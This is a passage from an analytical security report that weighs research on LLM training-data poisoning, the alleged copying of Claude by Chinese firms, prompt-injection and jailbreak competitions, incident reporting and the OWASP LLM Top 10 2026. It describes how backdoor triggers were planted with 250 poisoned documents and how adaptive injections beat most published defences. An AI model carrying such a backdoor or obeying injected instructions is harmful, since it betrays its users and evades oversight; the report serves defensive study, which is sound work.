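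Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the models to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

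The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Poisoning 0.1% of the tokens would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during training, without first turning each model into an assistant. This choice also makes the result less alarming, because a model that produces gibberish on command is of little use to a criminal. They found the same pattern with a second harmless behaviour, switching from English to German, in a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters.

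A third experiment tested an attack closer to what an attacker might want. The researchers fine-tuned two finished models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, to answer harmful requests only if the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when they increased the clean examples for Llama from 1,000 to 100,000. But developers choose their fine-tuning data much more carefully than their web text, so an attacker would probably need someone inside the company or one of its contractors to plant the examples.

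Souly and colleagues write that they "do not demonstrate any successful end-to-end poisoning attacks". They didn't test whether a backdoor planted at the start would survive the further training that developers do to make a model helpful and safe before release. When they continued training on clean text alone, the German backdoor slowly weakened. More complicated behaviour, such as an agent that misuses its tools in certain situations, may also take more than 250 examples.

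They also conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly the same while the larger training set offers more places to plant them. This is a reasonable extrapolation, but the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, which is small compared with leading commercial models, and the number needed may not stay near 250 at larger sizes.

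Publishing 250 similar pages is easy, but a developer's filters might remove random gibberish, and the attacker can't see which of his pages survive.

#### Has anyone done it?

The earlier poisoning attacks that Souly and colleagues review are also researchers' experiments. The companies that put instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons tampered with an assistant's memory, which leaves the model unchanged.

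Confirming a real case would be difficult. Ordinary tests don't reveal a backdoor, because the testers don't know the trigger. An investigator would have to come across it by chance, find the training documents that created it, and show that somebody had planted them on purpose, which would be hard because a few hundred strange pages could just as well be spam.

Public records don't help much either. Krawczyk and colleagues found 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on the website of the AI Vulnerability Database, a volunteer project. The report they reproduce describes a model that rates a neutral sentence differently depending on which country it mentions. They also cite a study that documented 89 "real-world" attack scenarios, using MITRE ATLAS as one of its two sources. ATLAS includes exercises, so this number can't show how many attacks criminals carried out, let alone how many involved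 poisoning.

### Copying: training on a rival's answers

The third kind of attack needs no flaw in the model. A company sends a rival's model many questions, stores the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. This is *distillation*, and developers routinely use it on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Security researchers call it model extraction when the owner hasn't agreed. The copier gets a model that behaves more like the original on the kinds of task the questions covered, but never obtains the original's weights.

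Attackers can use a model's reasoning and grades, as well as its answers, to train a copy. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accounts that Anthropic traced to the Chinese company DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. DeepSeek could then train a model on the steps as well as the result. The accounts also asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria. Such grades can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model tries many answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

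Anthropic published these accusations on 23 February 2026 and made larger ones later in the year:

| Made public | Accused company | Period of activity | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax | Not given | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 |
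| September | Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |

The June figures come from a letter to two US senators, described in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. The September figures come from Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

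The two Alibaba rows overlap by five weeks, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Even if all 28.8 million from the June letter fell within the overlap, Alibaba would still have averaged over 2 million exchanges a day for the rest of June and July, more than three times the earlier rate. Either the copying grew very quickly after Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic later linked more traffic to Alibaba. The much lower number of accounts in September is odd, but that figure may include only accounts active at the peak.

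DeepSeek is probably the most famous of the three companies in the February post, but it accounts for only about 150,000 exchanges, less than 1% of the total. MiniMax accounts for over 13 million.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies went through resellers, who run large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace any that Anthropic blocks. One reseller had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. The account totals therefore partly reflect the size of the resellers' business.

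By September, the method had changed. Moonshot, which makes the chatbot Kimi, allegedly forwarded its customers' questions to Claude and showed them the answers as Kimi's. Internazionale reports a similar accusation against DeepSeek and says both companies used the answers as training data. If this is true, Moonshot was getting both a working product and a supply of realistic questions. Its customers didn't know their messages were going to an American company. The Next Web reports that one relayed request contained working credentials connected with a Russian defence agency.

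Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Google and OpenAI, like Anthropic, said in February that Chinese companies were copying their models in coordinated campaigns. OpenAI had already suspected DeepSeek of copying its models in January 2025. The three American companies have since agreed to share information about such attempts, according to Music Business Worldwide.

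#### What the accused companies say

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed covered the February accusations. Alibaba did not respond to press enquiries in June and did not immediately respond in September. The Chinese government has rejected a US intelligence advisory that named six Chinese firms.

The fullest public defence came from Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Quoted in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, he says that distillation is a widely used technique and that Anthropic wants to hold back Chinese competitors. Three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime as well.

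Tian is right about the technique, and Anthropic says the same in its post. But this doesn't answer the accusation, which is about fraudulent accounts and breaking the terms of service. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic accused the companies of violating "corporate law", but Anthropic's post doesn't go that far. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for training Claude on song lyrics without a licence, which Anthropic defends as fair use. The lawsuit may make Anthropic's complaint look hypocritical, but it doesn't affect whether the copying took place.

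#### How good is the evidence?

Anthropic's accusations rest on its own records. It says it identified the companies through internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. Some of these details matched particular DeepSeek researchers or the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. Outsiders can't check any of this, because the February post contains conclusions and one approximate example of a prompt but no logs. Anthropic also has a political interest, since it argues in the same post that the copying strengthens the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China.

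Still, millions of repetitive requests from linked accounts are hard to explain as ordinary use. The best evidence is probably the MiniMax campaign, which Anthropic says it discovered while the campaign was still running. The timing fitted MiniMax's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved almost half its traffic to it within 24 hours, though many honest customers also switch on the first day.

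This counts as observed exploitation under the definition used for the other cases, though the evidence that the activity happened is much stronger than the evidence of who was responsible. There is less evidence about how much the copying helped. Anthropic claims that the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but its post contains no measurement of this. Only the accused companies could test the claim, by comparing a version of a model trained with Claude's answers to one trained without them.

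### Why copying spread and gradients didn't

The most obvious difference is how freely an attacker can query the model and see its output. A phisher normally can't see a detector's score or tell which part of the system caught him. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's four-layer defence against spam. The first layer looks for automated behaviour, so it tends to block the rapid test queries that many academic attacks require. The image and text classifiers that researchers usually attack are in the last layer. By contrast, a company that wants to copy Claude only needs an account to get a full answer to every question.

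Partial failure also sets back a copying attack less than a poisoning attack. If Anthropic blocks half of a rival's accounts, the rival keeps the answers it has already collected. A poisoner may have to wait months for a model's release to learn whether his documents had any effect, and he can't easily correct them.

An attacker also gains much more from copying. An adversarial example might keep one phishing page online for a few more hours, while a copied skill can improve a product with millions of users. At ten cents per exchange, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would have cost $1.3 million, while paying people $5 for each answer would have cost $65 million. Both prices are invented, and long programming tasks may cost much more than ten cents, but copying would still be cheaper even if the estimate were far off. OpenAI spent more than $100 million on GPT-4, according to Music Business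 Worldwide.

Criminals who want to get past a phishing detector can blur the logo on a page, which is easier than computing gradients. Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, said in 2022 that building a tool to produce many different attacks without leaving a recognisable mark on all of them takes more resources than the mathematical optimisation. A phisher who has already built such a tool has little reason to add gradients as long as his pages get through.

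That could change if detectors became good enough to stop the simple tricks, or if many companies built their filters on the same freely available model. In the second case, attackers could download the model and compute its gradients on their own computers, without sending any queries to the filters.

A security company can at least hide its detector's scores from strangers without inconveniencing its customers, but Anthropic can't hide Claude's answers because it sells them. Anthropic can check new accounts more strictly and search for suspicious patterns across them, but each request may look normal on its own, and the resellers mix these requests with other people's work.

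## What the cases share and where they differ

The table below compares the cases covered so far. The evidence levels apply MITRE's terms to each case, and "observed" means observed exploitation. The decisive step is the one without which the attack would have failed.

| Case | Surface | Evidence level | From publication to observed exploitation | What the attacker gets | Does the decisive step need a model? |
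|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Retrieved content | Demonstrated | None observed | A company's confidential data | Yes |
| Hidden text on web pages | Retrieved content | Attempts observed, no known victim | About three years, from the first paper to the ad-review scam | Recommendations or money | Yes |
| Cline | Prompts, then build pipeline | Observed | Began 12 days before publication | Publishing credentials | Yes |
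| Nx | Build pipeline | Observed | Three days | Users' passwords and tokens | No |
| Amazon Q | Build pipeline | Observed | No earlier publication known | Publicity | No |
| OpenClaw, four exercises | Servers, tools, retrieved content | Demonstrated | None observed | Control of a user's computer | In two of the four |
| ClawHavoc | Tools | Observed | No flaw to publish | Sensitive data from users' computers | No |
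| postmark-mcp | Tools | Observed | No flaw to publish | Copies of companies' emails | No |
| Ray | Servers | Observed | Began two months before the vendor's statement | Computing power | No |
| Langflow, 2026 flaw | Servers | Observed on decoys | Less than a day | Data on the server | No |
| LiteLLM | Build pipeline | Observed | No earlier publication known | Passwords and access keys | No |
| Evasion with gradients | Retrieved content | At most demonstrated | None observed in over a decade | A phishing page that stays online | Yes |
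| Poisoning | Training data | Feasible | None observed | A hidden trigger in a model | Yes |
| Copying | Prompts | Observed, by AI companies' accounts | About nine years | Training data for a rival model | Yes |

In all seven cases where the decisive step needs no model, someone other than a researcher carried out the attack. Of the six cases where that step does need a model, this is clearly true only of the Cline and copying cases.

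This contrast partly reflects how cases become well known. An ordinary flaw in AI software gets attention mainly when criminals use it, whereas a prompt injection against Copilot gets press coverage even without a victim. The one-click takeover of OpenClaw relied on an ordinary flaw and had no confirmed victim. The contrast would be smaller if the table included every flaw of that kind.

The delays vary too much for an average to be useful. In the Cline and Ray cases, attackers were active before the public knew of the flaw. EchoLeak could not have had a delay, because Microsoft fixed Copilot before the flaw was published. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) dates the first academic paper on model extraction to 2016. The nine-year delay for model copying runs from then to January 2025, when OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of copying its models.

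Attackers mostly took things that are useful whoever the victim is. A thief can use or sell a stolen cloud key without reading anything. EchoLeak would have given an attacker whatever documents one company had, which suits a spy better than an ordinary criminal, who would have needed to find a buyer.

At least four explanations could account for the gap between the attacks that have been demonstrated and those that attackers have used. They could all be true, but each fits some attacks much better than others.

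### Cheaper routes

If attackers simply choose whatever takes the least effort, they should not attack the model when an ordinary method gets them the same thing more easily. Phishers who blur a logo instead of computing gradients fit this well, as does TeamPCP, which collected thousands of companies' secrets mainly by taking over a security scanner.

Criminals also use AI tools in ways that don't depend on fooling a model. In May and June 2026, two waves of self-spreading malware, Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma, moved through software packages. The first wave compromised more than 170 packages, according to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*, a summary of an OWASP roundup. The malware used the configuration files of coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor, apparently as another place from which its code could run again.

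But prompt injection often takes little effort too. The attacker at Cline only had to write the title of a bug report. Copying also costs less than paying people to write the answers. The explanation therefore separates attacks by how much effort or money they take, not by whether they need a model.

EchoLeak was one of the harder attacks to develop. The email cost nothing to send, but specialists first had to find a way past a classifier, a link filter and a list of allowed sites. Microsoft could then block the attack for every customer at once. A criminal targeting the same company could instead send a phishing email that asks for a password, and reuse it against other companies.

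### What laboratory tests measure

Researchers and contestants have advantages that criminals lack. If those advantages explain the gap, real attackers should make many attempts and have few successes.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injections and *jailbreaks*, in which users persuade a model to ignore its own limits. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks got through, often because they had tested against a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues used *adaptive* attacks, in which the attacker tries a text, looks at the response and revises the text to suit the defence. Against most of the defences, these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

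MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, is a typical example. One fixed attack text worked against it 2% of the time, while an automated adaptive search found at least one working text within 800 tries for 96% of tasks. The two percentages therefore measure different things.

The team also ran a competition with over 500 participants. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the team could compare with the automated search, which succeeded in 69% of them. Most individual attempts still failed. In one challenge, a defence repeated the user's request after the untrusted text, and only 0.2% to 0.3% of the submissions against GPT-5 Mini worked.

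Even these rates depend on the attackers. Participants succeeded in 23.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash when a detector called PromptGuard protected it, but in only 9.3% when it had no protection. A detector is unlikely to make a model easier to fool, so the difference probably reflects who attempted each challenge or how much they had learned by then.

Nasr and colleagues didn't run their search against defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside text. The attack would have failed against these defences in most of their scenarios, but the defences suit only a limited range of tasks.

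*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a larger competition, which Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. They invited the public to attack agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated scenarios. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on every kind of harmful behaviour the organisers had chosen.

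The paper reports an overall success rate of 12.7% because it divides successes by the number of user sessions, which contained almost four attempts on average. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%.

#### Five hundred tries and five hundred readers

Someone who can keep trying will usually get through eventually. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is:

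1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try has a 0.5% chance of success, 500 tries have a 92% chance of at least one success. A contestant should do better than that, because she sees each answer and can use it to improve her next attempt.

A person who hides text on a web page may also reach 500 AI assistants, but they all read the same text. If the text fails on a widely used model, it will probably fail on most of the assistants that run on that model, so the 500 attempts are far from independent. The attacker doesn't know which tools the assistants have and usually never finds out why the text failed.

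Failed attempts can also warn the victim. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes an attack by the security company Salt Labs on Manus, an agent that can read its user's Gmail. Manus detected the hidden instructions in an early email and told the owner. The researchers tried other disguises until one got Manus to run their code. Manus reported that email too, but only after the code had run.

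The number of successful attacks also overstates the number of weaknesses. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment with two automated attack tools, one of which found 7,132 working injections and the other 4,282. When researchers trained the same small model to resist one collection or the other, the larger collection gave worse protection. New attacks hijacked up to 19 of 40 test tasks after training on the larger collection, compared with 11 after training on the smaller one. The test was small, but the researchers' explanation is plausible: once a tool finds a trick that works, it tends to repeat it in different words.

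#### Where this explanation falls short

Criminals can also rehearse an attack by opening their own account with a popular assistant, making as many attempts as the service allows and sending only the best one to a victim. In the 2025 competition, attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on others. Dziemian and colleagues found strategies that carried over to 21 of their 41 scenarios, although they also published 95 attacks that worked on the model Qwen but on none of the closed-source models.

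EchoLeak and Cline also don't fit well with the explanation that conditions are harder outside the laboratory, because researchers' attacks worked on a live product in the first case and on a copy of a live set-up in the second. Real attackers also don't seem to be making many serious attempts, since hardly any of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed tried to extract data. Harder conditions can explain why attacks fail, but they don't easily explain why so few serious ones are attempted, unless criminals have already tested attacks beforehand and given up.

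Newer tests come closer to real conditions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a three-week Gray Swan bounty for indirect prompt injections against production agent harnesses, the software around the model in finished products. Contestants in a bounty are still invited to attack, so they don't risk getting caught.

### Attacks that nobody sees

Criminals may be using these attacks without anyone noticing. If so, most known cases should come from places where outsiders can look, and others should come to light late or by accident.

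The table fits this fairly well. Outsiders can inspect package registries, add-on marketplaces and exposed servers, but Microsoft holds the records that could show misuse of EchoLeak. Some of the observed cases also came to light partly by chance. LiteLLM's users noticed the malware because a programming error crashed their computers. A researcher found the malicious Cline bug report only because the project was public and a public archive had kept a copy.

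#### Where researchers can report flaws

Piao and colleagues studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. These policies set out which flaws outsiders should report and how. Of the companies, 36% had no public reporting channel, and only 18% mentioned AI in their policies. A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it. The maker of the code editor Cursor, for example, has fixed prompt injection flaws although its policy doesn't mention AI.

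Companies whose policies mention AI accept reports of some attacks more often than others. Of the 14 policies that mention prompt injection, ten accept reports of it. Nine of the ten that mention model extraction, which threatens the company's own property, accept reports of it. Only three of the 11 that mention jailbreaks accept them. One reason Google gives for not accepting them is that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session.

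Piao and colleagues then compared the policies with about 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database and with 359 papers from four security conferences (the abstract gives 260). More than half of the papers were about adversarial examples, poisoning or model extraction, but model theft and adversarial examples made up less than 10% of the incidents. Discrimination or toxic content accounted for 26% of the incidents, failures and limitations of the system for 25%, and misinformation for 15%.

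This mismatch is weak evidence that attacks on models are rare. The database depends heavily on media reports, and the media are more likely to cover a chatbot's offensive answer than a stolen token. The incidents also end in December 2024, before nearly every case in the table. Piao and colleagues acknowledge that companies may quietly fix technical flaws and that attackers may go undetected. Disclosure policies are also only indirect evidence, since they cover reports of flaws, and a company with an excellent policy can still fail to notice a theft.

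Even when a company fixes a flaw, outsiders may not learn how. According to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*, OpenAI didn't explain how it had fixed ZombieAgent.

#### What incident reports leave out

Laws on reporting AI incidents would not cover many of these attacks. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the legal definitions. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a leading model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A company whose assistant leaks a customer list might not have to report it under either definition, though data-protection law may require a separate notice.

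Near misses are even less likely to be publicly recorded. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking them in AI, while some other high-risk industries routinely collect them. A prompt injection that an assistant refuses to follow may therefore go unreported, although it would be evidence of an attempted attack.

Detection still depends partly on people. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The study covered incidents in general, and users are much less likely to notice an injection designed to return a normal answer than an outage.

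Existing records can also lack the details an investigator needs. Pustozerova and colleagues found no security reporting standard for agents. The AI Act requires logs, but not specifically of the agent's tool calls or what it wrote to its memory. Without the memory record, an investigator may not be able to tell a planted instruction from something the user asked the agent to remember. In the AI Incident Database, the field for an attacker's intent is optional, and Krawczyk and colleagues found that most reports contain only basic information, so nobody can reliably filter it for deliberate attacks.

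#### Who collects the evidence

Much of the field data comes from security companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. This gives them a reason to exaggerate, and some of their headlines are exaggerated. What they sell probably also affects where they look. Sysdig found attacks on servers by running decoy servers, and Koi found malicious add-ons by auditing a marketplace.

AI developers often have the opposite interest. Microsoft, for example, benefits when customers believe that nobody exploited EchoLeak, but Anthropic has a political reason to publicise copying by Chinese companies. Evidence from organisations with less at stake, such as PyPI's download counts, is therefore especially valuable, but it is scarce.

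#### What should have surfaced by now

Unseen attacks are hard to rule out, because a lack of evidence is compatible with them. But large thefts tend to have visible consequences. Security companies were analysing an archive of TeamPCP's stolen data five months after the attack on LiteLLM, and the group has threatened to publish victims' data. If criminals had used attacks like EchoLeak on a similar scale, some of the stolen documents would probably have appeared in extortion cases by now. A spy who copied a few mailboxes would have no reason to tell anyone, so unseen exploitation is much more plausible on a small scale than on a large one.

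### A gap that may be closing

Until recently, few AI systems could do anything a thief wanted. If that is what held criminals back, exploitation should increase as people give agents more access, starting with the agents that can do the most.

Cline is a clear example. Its agent could run commands on a build machine, and the first known malicious injection arrived 38 days after the developers switched the agent on. Consumers are also giving agents access to more that attackers could steal. TechRadar cites a 2026 survey by Menlo in which 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 20% to financial accounts, though those shares probably refer to people who already use agents.

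More capable models don't necessarily resist attacks better. In both Gray Swan competitions, a model's capability was only weakly related to its resistance. As an agent becomes more useful to its owner, it can also become more useful to an attacker who takes control of it.

There are some signs that attackers are preparing. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools to target agents, though tools in development are not yet attacks. Help Net Security describes an instruction that Forcepoint found on many sites, possibly placed there to test which AI systems obey it. If so, someone is trying to get feedback that people who plant hidden text usually lack. The clearest recent use of prompt injection came from a legitimate company, Alibaba Cloud. After The Hacker News and others reported it, the company said it would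 stop.

The history of evasion suggests that attackers may never adopt some published attacks. Researchers have been publishing gradient-based evasion attacks for over a decade, but criminals are still not known to use them. A lack of suitable targets can't explain this, because phishing detectors have used image classifiers for years. Mail assistants are becoming a similar case. Researchers published indirect prompt injection in 2023 and were still finding ways to steal data through Copilot in 2026, but there were no known victims.

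The method for copying AI models was public for years before anyone accused a company of using it on a large scale, probably because few models were worth copying. Once they were, the numbers in Anthropic's accusations rose sharply between February and September 2026. A technique that criminals have ignored for years can therefore become common within months if its targets become valuable enough.

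## How defenders decide what to fix first

Security teams can't prepare for every attack researchers publish, but they sometimes have to act before an attack has victims. Many use a published ranking or score to decide what to fix first. OWASP's 2026 list for LLM applications is a good place to start because its makers tried to check experts' opinions against public records, and two of them described how.

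OWASP (2026) dates the new edition to 3 August. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's summary, gives the new order:

| 2026 rank | Entry | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 |
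| 8 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 |

Improper output handling fell the furthest on the list, although it now explicitly covers programs that automatically load web addresses in a model's answer. In EchoLeak, data left Copilot that way, and a complete link filter would have stopped the leak. A builder who works down the list would make that fix last.

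### Blending votes and records

Experts alone set the order of earlier editions of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. Lambros and Wilson (2026) explain in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* how the project added data. They both lead the list, but they present the paper as their own exploratory analysis, which has not been peer reviewed.

They collected 7,714 records from three databases of software flaws and from AIAAIC, a collection of AI-related harms and controversies. Three language models sorted the records into 20 candidate risks plus an out-of-scope category, and 6,639 records received a usable label. Separately, about 29 practitioners scored the importance of each risk. Invicti describes the vote as the judgement of "hundreds of practitioners", which seems to confuse the voters with the much larger group that helped write the list.

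The experts' ranking counts for three quarters of the result and the data for one quarter. Lambros and Wilson first put both on a common scale, where 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Here is the calculation for three of the 20 risks, with invented scores:

| Risk | Experts | Data | Blend at 75/25 | Blend at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | −0.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
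| C | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.9 |

For risk A, the 75/25 blend is 0.75 × 1.6 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 1.1. Risk C overtakes B because the experts scored the two almost equally and C scores higher on the data. Risk A still ranks first, but C would rank first if the weights were equal.

Lambros and Wilson chose the weights rather than deriving them from the data, because they wanted the data to move a risk up or down without overturning the experts' consensus. This is defensible for a list that has always rested on practitioners' judgement, but it also made the blended order certain to look much like the experts' vote.

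Because both sets of scores are uncertain, Lambros and Wilson repeat the calculation 16,000 times with slightly different values. Prompt injection ranked in the top three in 99% of these runs, and sensitive information disclosure in 95%. The entries now ranked 7 to 10 each reached the top five in fewer than 5% of runs. Because the runs don't establish an order among these four, Lambros and Wilson don't give one. The published list numbers them anyway, so misinformation's place above improper output handling means little.

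The entries for data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, and vector and embedding weaknesses have no usable data score, because the records didn't allow an estimate of how many real cases the models had missed. Their positions come from the expert vote alone. For poisoning, which is in fifth place, this fits the lack of any known case.

### Weak agreement

Lambros and Wilson used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the two rankings agree. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They got 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the rankings may agree no better than chance or may agree moderately well.

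These five risks differ most. The ranks are out of 20, with the plausible range in brackets:

| Risk | Experts' rank | Rank in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) |
| Attacks on MCP tool interfaces | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) |
| Use of LLMs as weapons | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) |

Prompt injection's twelfth-place ranking made headlines, but its range runs from fourth to eighteenth. Memory poisoning, which the experts ranked fourth, has no entry of its own in the published ten. For now, the prompt injection entry covers instructions that persist in memory. The working group is holding back six new candidates.

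According to the OWASP document quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, there are few records of prompt injection because "teams fight injection hard", which means fewer working attacks reach a public database. Invicti goes further and concludes that the defences are working. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the tests by Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks beat most published defences.

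Lambros has a better explanation in RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026). A CVE entry describes a specific flaw in a specific version of a product. Prompt injection often has no version number and no patch, and the vendor may not agree that anything is broken. The count would then be low whether or not criminals were using the technique.

Lambros and Wilson say that memory poisoning and attacks on tool interfaces are too new to have left many records, which is also plausible. But if a low count can be explained by good defences for one risk and by newness for another, it's hard to see what record could show that the experts are wrong.

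The gap for misinformation runs in the opposite direction, and the list and the paper interpret it differently. According to the list, as quoted by Invicti, the record shows that such failures happen "more often than the vote assumes". Lambros and Wilson could check the records behind this gap least well, so they warn that it doesn't measure how much experts underrate the risk.

### What the records count

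Of the 6,639 labelled records, 6,297 (95%) come from the three databases of software flaws. Most of these records only announce a flaw, so a flaw that nobody has exploited counts as much as one that criminals have used against thousands of servers. The study mainly compares what experts worry about with what researchers and vendors have reported. Most of the records don't show what has caused real harm, although the security engineer Advait Patel, quoted by ReversingLabs, says the incident data does. OWASP (2026), in its September announcement, also describes the research as drawing on "thousands of real-world AI security incidents".

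The other 342 records, from AIAAIC, read like news stories, and many describe people using AI to cause harm, such as by making deepfakes. More than a third of all labelled records (2,394) were out of scope, including those about biased hiring tools and faulty facial recognition.

One of the paper's explanations doesn't fit its own numbers. Lambros and Wilson attribute the 863 records of "weaponized" use of LLMs to a broad definition that includes deepfakes and AI-written disinformation. Their source for such stories is AIAAIC, which supplied only 342 records in total, so at least 521 of the 863 must come from databases of software flaws. Those databases probably contain few deepfakes, and the models may have mislabelled many of the records.

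The AIAAIC records can also have a large effect on the ranking. For 16 of the 20 risks, Lambros and Wilson had no measurement of the classifier's *recall* on these records (the share of the true cases in a category that it finds), so they assumed it was about 1%. Taken at face value, this means each record found stands for about a hundred. They call the assumption conservative, but it can make a risk look major on the basis of a handful of news stories. If misinformation is one of the 16, this could account for much of its second place.

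#### Which way should the correction go?

*Precision* is the share of the records in a category that really belong there. It was 93% for prompt injection but only 13% for vector and embedding weaknesses. Anyone who wants the true number of cases has to correct for both kinds of error:

true cases = labelled records × precision ÷ recall

Suppose the models put 200 records in a category with a precision of 13%. Only 26 of them belong there, so correcting for precision lowers the estimate from 200 to 26. If the models found half of all the real cases, correcting for recall raises it to 52.

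Lambros and Wilson write that categories with low precision get "large upward corrections" because much of their count is noise. But noise is a reason to lower a count. They also write that categories above 50% precision get a moderate downward correction. The correction would then switch from upward to downward at 50%, although nothing in the arithmetic changes there.

The model may calculate correctly, with the mistake only in the explanation. Even if the calculation is wrong, the effect on the published list would be limited. The vote alone determines where vector and embedding weaknesses rank, so the entry most at risk of being ranked too high is hidden context exposure, which has a precision of 31%. If the model did raise it, it belongs lower in the data ranking.

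#### The robustness test

Lambros and Wilson call the ranking robust because four "frontier" models, given the same labelling job, didn't produce a better one. But three of the four had originally labelled the records, and all four date from 2024 or 2025. The test shows that the order of the data ranking doesn't depend much on which of these models labels the records, but it can't show that the experts are right.

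Another problem is that the test's answer key partly reflects the answers of the models it is supposed to grade. One author labelled 1,200 records by hand, first without seeing the models' answers and then again after seeing them. His blind labels differed from the models' consensus on about 900 records (75%), and his final labels differed on 553. He therefore switched to the models' answer on at least about 350 records, though he may have been right to do so.

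Another OWASP group had labelled a second set of 46 incidents involving agents, and the labels matched in only 26% of them, or about 12. Agreement this low looks more like a reason for caution than the modest corroboration Lambros and Wilson take it to be.

To its credit, the ranking was published with its labels, the disagreements and most of its limitations, and few security rankings give critics this much to work with. The data aren't yet good enough to correct the experts, and giving the data a quarter of the weight may be too much.

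Lambros suggests spending first on risks that rank high in both the vote and the records, such as sensitive information disclosure, because he treats the two rankings as independent evidence. They aren't very independent, since people who vote on AI risks also read the published advisories. He gives sounder advice when he says that a company's data about its own exposure is more useful than any published ranking.

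### Scores for known flaws

When security teams have a list of 200 uninstalled updates, they use scores attached to individual CVE entries to decide which to install first, because a ranking of broad risks doesn't help much with that decision.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. The base score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, whether it needs an account or some action by the victim, and how much damage it can do. The base score doesn't change when criminals start using the flaw. Ray's open job interface scored above 9, and so did EchoLeak in Microsoft's rating, although attackers used the Ray flaw for months and nobody is known to have used EchoLeak.

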